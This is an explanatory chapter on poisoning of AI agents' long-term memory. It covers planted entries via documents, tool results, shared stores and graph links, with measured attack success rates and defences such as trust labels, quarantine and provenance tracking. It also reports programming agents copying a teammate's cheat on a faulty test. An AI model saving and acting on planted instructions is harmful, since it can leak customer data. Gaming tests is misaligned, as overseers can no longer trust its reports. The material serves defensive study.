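Research on such controls seems to lag behind research on building memory. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a survey of 435 papers on always-on agents, which found that the field pays more attention to accumulating and retrieving what agents store than to governing it or recovering from errors. Recovery can also require more than restoring memory. Returning the customer-service agent's memory to its state at round 50 would remove the lesson about refunds, but the shop would still have to deal with any refunds the agent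 had already paid.

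## How false and planted memories enter and spread

The strategies that weakened the coding agent's refusals did harm even though they came from real bug fixes. Other entries are false from the start because the agent made a mistake or somebody planted them. Either way, the agent later reads the entry as its own experience and may write new entries that repeat it.

### How one bad record leads to others

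Suppose the payment service had simply been down for ten minutes on 3 March. The agent added a version header, tried again after the service had recovered, and recorded the header as the fix. At the next outage it finds this record, changes the header, succeeds because the service has again recovered, and saves a second record that seems to confirm the first.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured how retrieved memories affected the outputs of three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o mini. One answered questions about hospital records by writing code, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks in network traffic. Each agent saved its past tasks with its outputs and retrieved one to four similar tasks as examples for a new one. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output. This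 helps if the old output was right, but otherwise the agent repeats the error.

The team compared four rules for adding records. Under the strictest rule, the software saved an output only if it matched the known correct answer. This check stood in for a careful human reviewer.

| Records added | Hospital records, accuracy (%) | Driving, success (%) | Network attacks, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
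| None after a small starting set | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Only correct ones | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Saving everything was clearly worse than saving nothing new in two of the three jobs. To test whether bad records were the cause, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving tasks with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's old outputs with correct ones. Errors were accumulating when the agent saved everything or used the language model to decide what to save, since the gap between the two versions grew over time in both cases, but the gap closed under the strict rule.

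As a rough example, if an agent retrieves a bad record in ten later tasks, copies the error in 30% of them and saves every result, each bad record produces three more on average. A filter that stops 80% of the copies cuts this to 0.6, so the error gradually dies out.

The team also tested two deletion rules. One removed records the agent had rarely retrieved recently, and the other removed records it had retrieved several times with poor results. Combined with the strict check, the second rule raised accuracy on hospital records from 38.9% to 42.7% and on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%. With the language model as judge, the same rule lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because the judge's mistakes caused the rule to delete good records.

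Using both deletion rules with the strict check gave 42.9% on hospital records with only 248 records instead of 1,012. (The published formula deletes a record only if it fails both tests. But the store ended up smaller than under either rule alone, so the software probably deleted records that failed either one.)

Some deleted records were correct but misleading. A checkout release that failed because of a full disk looks much like one that failed because of a missing header, but it needs a different fix. The strict check requires a list of correct answers, which is rarely available in real use. The web shop has no such list, but its agent can approximate the check by saving a fix only after testing with and without it, as in the fuller diary entry for 3 March.

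### Who can write to an agent's memory

In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false or harmful entries in an agent's memory. The attacker seldom needs direct access to the store, because the agent can save a false claim that a user tells it or that it reads in a web page, email or tool result. If several agents share a store, a false entry saved by one agent can mislead the rest.

Suppose that on 20 April the web-shop agent reads a public forum about payment errors. A post falsely claims that the payment team now collects error logs at an outside address, and the agent notes this in its diary. On 5 May the agent finds the note and sends the address a log that contains customer data. By then the forum post is no longer in the context window, and the diary entry states the claim in the agent's own words.

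In ordinary prompt injection, hidden instructions in a text affect the session in which the model reads them. Memory extends the effect to later sessions. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) notes that a planted entry is harmless until something activates it, so there may be nothing to detect when the agent saves it. Retrieval doesn't filter out such entries either, because it ranks memories by similarity without checking whether they deserve trust (*The Price of Safety*, 2026).

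A graph can pass one false link on to many answers. In a text diary, the forum's claim comes up mainly in searches that resemble it. In a graph, any question that reaches the payment service, whether about refunds, releases or invoices, is one step away from the service's false link to an "outside support team". *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) cites earlier work in which false relations led to wrong answers to several different queries once the graph was built. The agent may also store conclusions it draws from the false link as further links.

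### Early demonstrations

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assumed a powerful attacker who could add a few records to the agent's memory and inspect the embedding model used to search it. The agent retrieved the planted records only when a user's request contained a particular phrase, so it otherwise behaved normally. The team attacked a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a hospital-records agent, using fewer than one planted record per thousand.

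The abstract gives an average success rate of over 80%, which later papers repeat. But the paper's introduction reports that the planted records were retrieved 82% of the time and that the attack succeeded from end to end 63% of the time. The 63% figure is the better measure of the danger, and reaching it requires access that few outsiders have.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, MINJA, that needs only an ordinary account on an agent whose users share one memory. The attacker sends requests that lead the agent to write misleading records, which it later retrieves when answering other users. With agents running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 98.2% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and 76.8% of victims' later requests produced the reasoning the attacker wanted.

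The attack succeeded 57% of the time on one set of hospital records and 99% of the time on a shopping task with GPT-4o. The memory stores were nearly empty at first. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of legitimate requests from 25 to 100, success on those hospital records fell from 69% to 31%, though it stayed above 80% on two other tasks. Two of the three agents saved every result, the rule that performed worst in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues.

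### Tests on models from 2026

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker who controls one document that a user shows to an assistant. The attacker could not see the memory or any later conversation. The table shows how often six models saved a planted memory when they managed their own memory, and how often they acted on a planted memory in a related task once it was in their context window.

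| Model | Saved false preferences or beliefs (%) | Saved memories meant to change actions (%) | Acted on them in a related task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 6.5 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 67.0 | 89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 81.0 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 88.5 | 80 |

Measured across all its stages, the attack changed the assistant's behaviour in 41% to 74% of related conversations and its actions in 3% to 66% of related tasks. It succeeded at most 5% of the time in unrelated ones. Sonnet 4.6 was much better than the other models at refusing to save harmful entries, but it still acted on those already in its memory more than half the time.

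The harness matters as well. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, added one malicious instruction to one tool result and then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. They repeated this with five memory systems and the model GPT-5.6 Luna. These are the results after an automated search for more effective wording:

| Memory system | Instruction stored (%) | Retrieved in later tasks (%) | Followed in later tasks (%) | Runs affected at least once (%) |
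|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9 | 93.4 | 44.0 | 71.0 |
| Graphiti | 100.0 | 30.6 | 9.3 | 30.1 |
| Letta | 95.7 | 72.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 |
| Mem0 | 77.4 | 71.7 | 21.0 | 39.8 |
| Memora | 98.9 | 92.8 | 29.8 | 66.7 |

Agents also copied the instruction into new entries. Depending on the system, 37% to 63% of later tasks that retrieved the instruction received at least one copy made after the original attack. Deleting only the first entry would have left these copies in place.

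When Yang and colleagues filled the memory beforehand with about 50 ordinary conversations and mixed tasks from different fields, the agent followed the instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks. Even so, Memora's agents followed it at least once in 45% of runs, while Letta's agents never did.

### False links in graph memories

Graphiti did best in that test partly by accident. It stored the tool result word for word, but its search returned facts about relations, which often didn't include the malicious instruction. The same loss of detail can remove a useful condition from the web shop's notes.

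A false fact fits into a graph much more easily than an instruction does. In *ShadowMerge*, Luo, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested false relations planted by an ordinary user in a shared graph memory. Each false relation concerned the same thing as a true one but gave a different value, like a second link naming the wrong team for the payment service. Using GPT-5.5 and Mem0's graph, they planted 113 such relations and asked five related questions about each. On average, 93.8% of the answers were the ones the attacker wanted. Answers to unrelated questions barely changed, so the attack wouldn't have shown up as a general drop in quality.

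Simply stating the false claim worked only 29% of the time, because the software often failed to turn it into a link that later searches found. In a smaller check on Graphiti, the full attack succeeded 80% of the time. The graphs were small, with 20 to 40 background conversations, and the attacker had to guess what other users would ask. Still, the results suggest that a graph's resistance to planted instructions is a poor predictor of its resistance to planted facts.

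Mem0 kept both the true and the false relations and left the model to choose between them. Closing the older link, as Zep does, wouldn't be safer if the false statement arrived last, because that would close the true link.

### Attempts in real products

Companies have already tried to plant memories in commercial assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Most were behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

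The companies were legitimate businesses promoting themselves. Microsoft confirmed the attempts but did not measure how many succeeded or identify anyone they harmed. Its examples of bad investments and unsafe advice are hypothetical. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours.

Live products can store planted memories. Pulipaka and colleagues took 25 attacks that had worked in their tests and tried them by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi did so in 22. Because the team chose attacks that had already succeeded, these numbers don't measure how common the problem is.

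### Spread between agents

A memory shared by several agents lets all of them benefit when one discovers the version header, but it can spread bad habits the same way. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating spreads in teams of programming agents. Each problem had a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and allowed agents to report the fault instead.

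Agents could open a file of their teammates' programs from the previous round. When the file contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected helped somewhat, but the program still showed agents how to pass the test, and most copied it. In a version where an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that then saw one still cheated.

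These experiments mostly concern visible work by teammates, not long-term memory. In the closest test of memory, a new agent received only the notes of an agent that had seen an accepted cheat. On a new problem, 39% of these new agents cheated, compared with 32% when the first agent had seen an empty file. When the same agent continued in one conversation, the figures were 70% and 32%. Seeing an accepted cheat greatly increased cheating within a context window, but hardly increased it through notes. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat in a shared memory would have a lasting effect.

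Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and results varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 Luna agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came early. After one warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. This suggests that entries in a shared diary need to be checked before other agents can read them as approved solutions.

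### What defences stop and what they cost

| Defence | What it can stop | What can get past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before writing | Obvious instructions and failed fixes | A plausible false fact | Wrongly rejected entries |
| Trust labels on sources | Actions based on outside claims | A forged or lost label | Less use of true outside information |
| Separate stores for each user | Entries planted by other users | A malicious document the user opens | No shared learning |
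| Quarantine | Use of an entry before anyone confirms it | A mistaken confirmation | Delay and extra questions |
| Removal of derived entries | Copies and conclusions that outlast the original | Copies with no recorded source | Detailed records and some lost good notes |

Checking memories before they are stored is the easiest defense to add, but it works badly against false facts. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a filter that caught 83% of ordinary prompt injections and wrongly flagged only 1.5% of harmless text containing suspicious words. The same filter blocked none of 360 planted memories. The sentence "the payment team collects logs at this address" contains no suspicious instruction, so a filter would have to check whether it is true.

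More specific filters don't transfer well to other agents. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag requests that claimed one patient's data was under another's name. It caught 131 of 135 attacks on one hospital dataset but none on the shopping and question-answering agents. A general instruction to flag anything risky caught 123 of the 135, but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests. Rewriting entries before storage had no effect on average against the false relations planted by Luo and colleagues, since a good paraphrase keeps the false fact. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that checks made when an entry is saved work much less well when the attack is less direct.

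Instructions to the model can help more. Optimised instructions not to save memories based only on outside text cut GPT-5.4's rate of saving false preferences from 99.4% to zero, and the model still saved memories when users asked. Kimi K2.6's rate fell to 6.2%, but rose to 64.6% once the attacker adapted to the defence.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) combines several checks into a score between 0 and 1. Its system compares an answer with the known correct one, looks for dangerous patterns, and can run any code in isolation. It stores only high-scoring entries and later ranks them by both trust and similarity. Comparing answers this way has the same limitation as the strict rule for honest errors.

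An agent that judges trust by content alone favours false claims that are stated confidently. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) therefore scores both the content and the source, and uses the lower score. For example, a forum post that scores 0.9 for its convincing wording and 0.2 for its source gets a trust score of 0.2.

Such a score is hard to use for ranking search results. Suppose the harness adds a bonus to the similarity of each note from a trusted source. An outside note has a similarity of 0.85, and a less relevant note by the shop's staff has 0.75. With a bonus of 0.05, the outside note still ranks first, even if an attacker planted it. With a bonus of 0.20, the staff note ranks first, but it would also outrank a true outside note that the agent needs. *Utility Under Attack* concludes that no setting of this kind of bonus was usable in its tests.

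A gate that excludes or restricts untrusted entries can work better. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), about 80% of injections succeeded without information on the source and none succeeded with it. The gate also kept poisoning between agents close to zero. But the result depends on accurate labels, and some attacks succeeded again when the attacker made an entry look like the agent's own work.

Other systems let the agent read outside claims but not use them to authorise important actions. The web-shop agent could mention the forum's address to a colleague, but the harness would block it from sending customer data there. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* requires any note derived from an untrusted source to inherit that source's low trust level, so the agent can't raise a claim's trust level by rewriting it in its diary.

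*Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) tested how well this works on six models. Showing the labels to the model was nearly enough for four of them but clearly not for the other two. Having the software enforce the labels doesn't depend on the model following them, but the system then has to withhold outside facts, ask the user about them, or let them expire. Expiry also removes true facts. If the system merges a trusted note with an untrusted one, it may start to treat the user's own statement as untrusted and ask for the same detail again.

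Separate stores would block MINJA and the false relations of Luo and colleagues unless the attacker took over another user's account. They don't protect against a malicious document that the user opens, and they prevent an agent from using what it learned from one customer to help another. A reasonable compromise for the web shop would be a private store for each customer and a shared one for technical rules that staff have checked.

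Quarantine keeps a new entry out of ordinary searches until a person or a second source confirms it. Holding the forum's address there would do little harm, but the news about Lyon, only three days old on 5 May, might still be held there as well. Vaid's results suggest that the harness should hide a doubtful entry completely, because a line stating that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Nobody has yet tested whether removing the cheat from the record would stop the spread.

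Once a false entry is in memory, the developer has to remove both it and everything derived from it, as when erasing personal data. *Ask, Forget, Repair* found that retracting a malicious source works only if the agent's own notes record where they came from. If the web-shop agent's release checklist includes "send logs to the payment team's new address" without a source, a search for entries derived from the forum won't find it.
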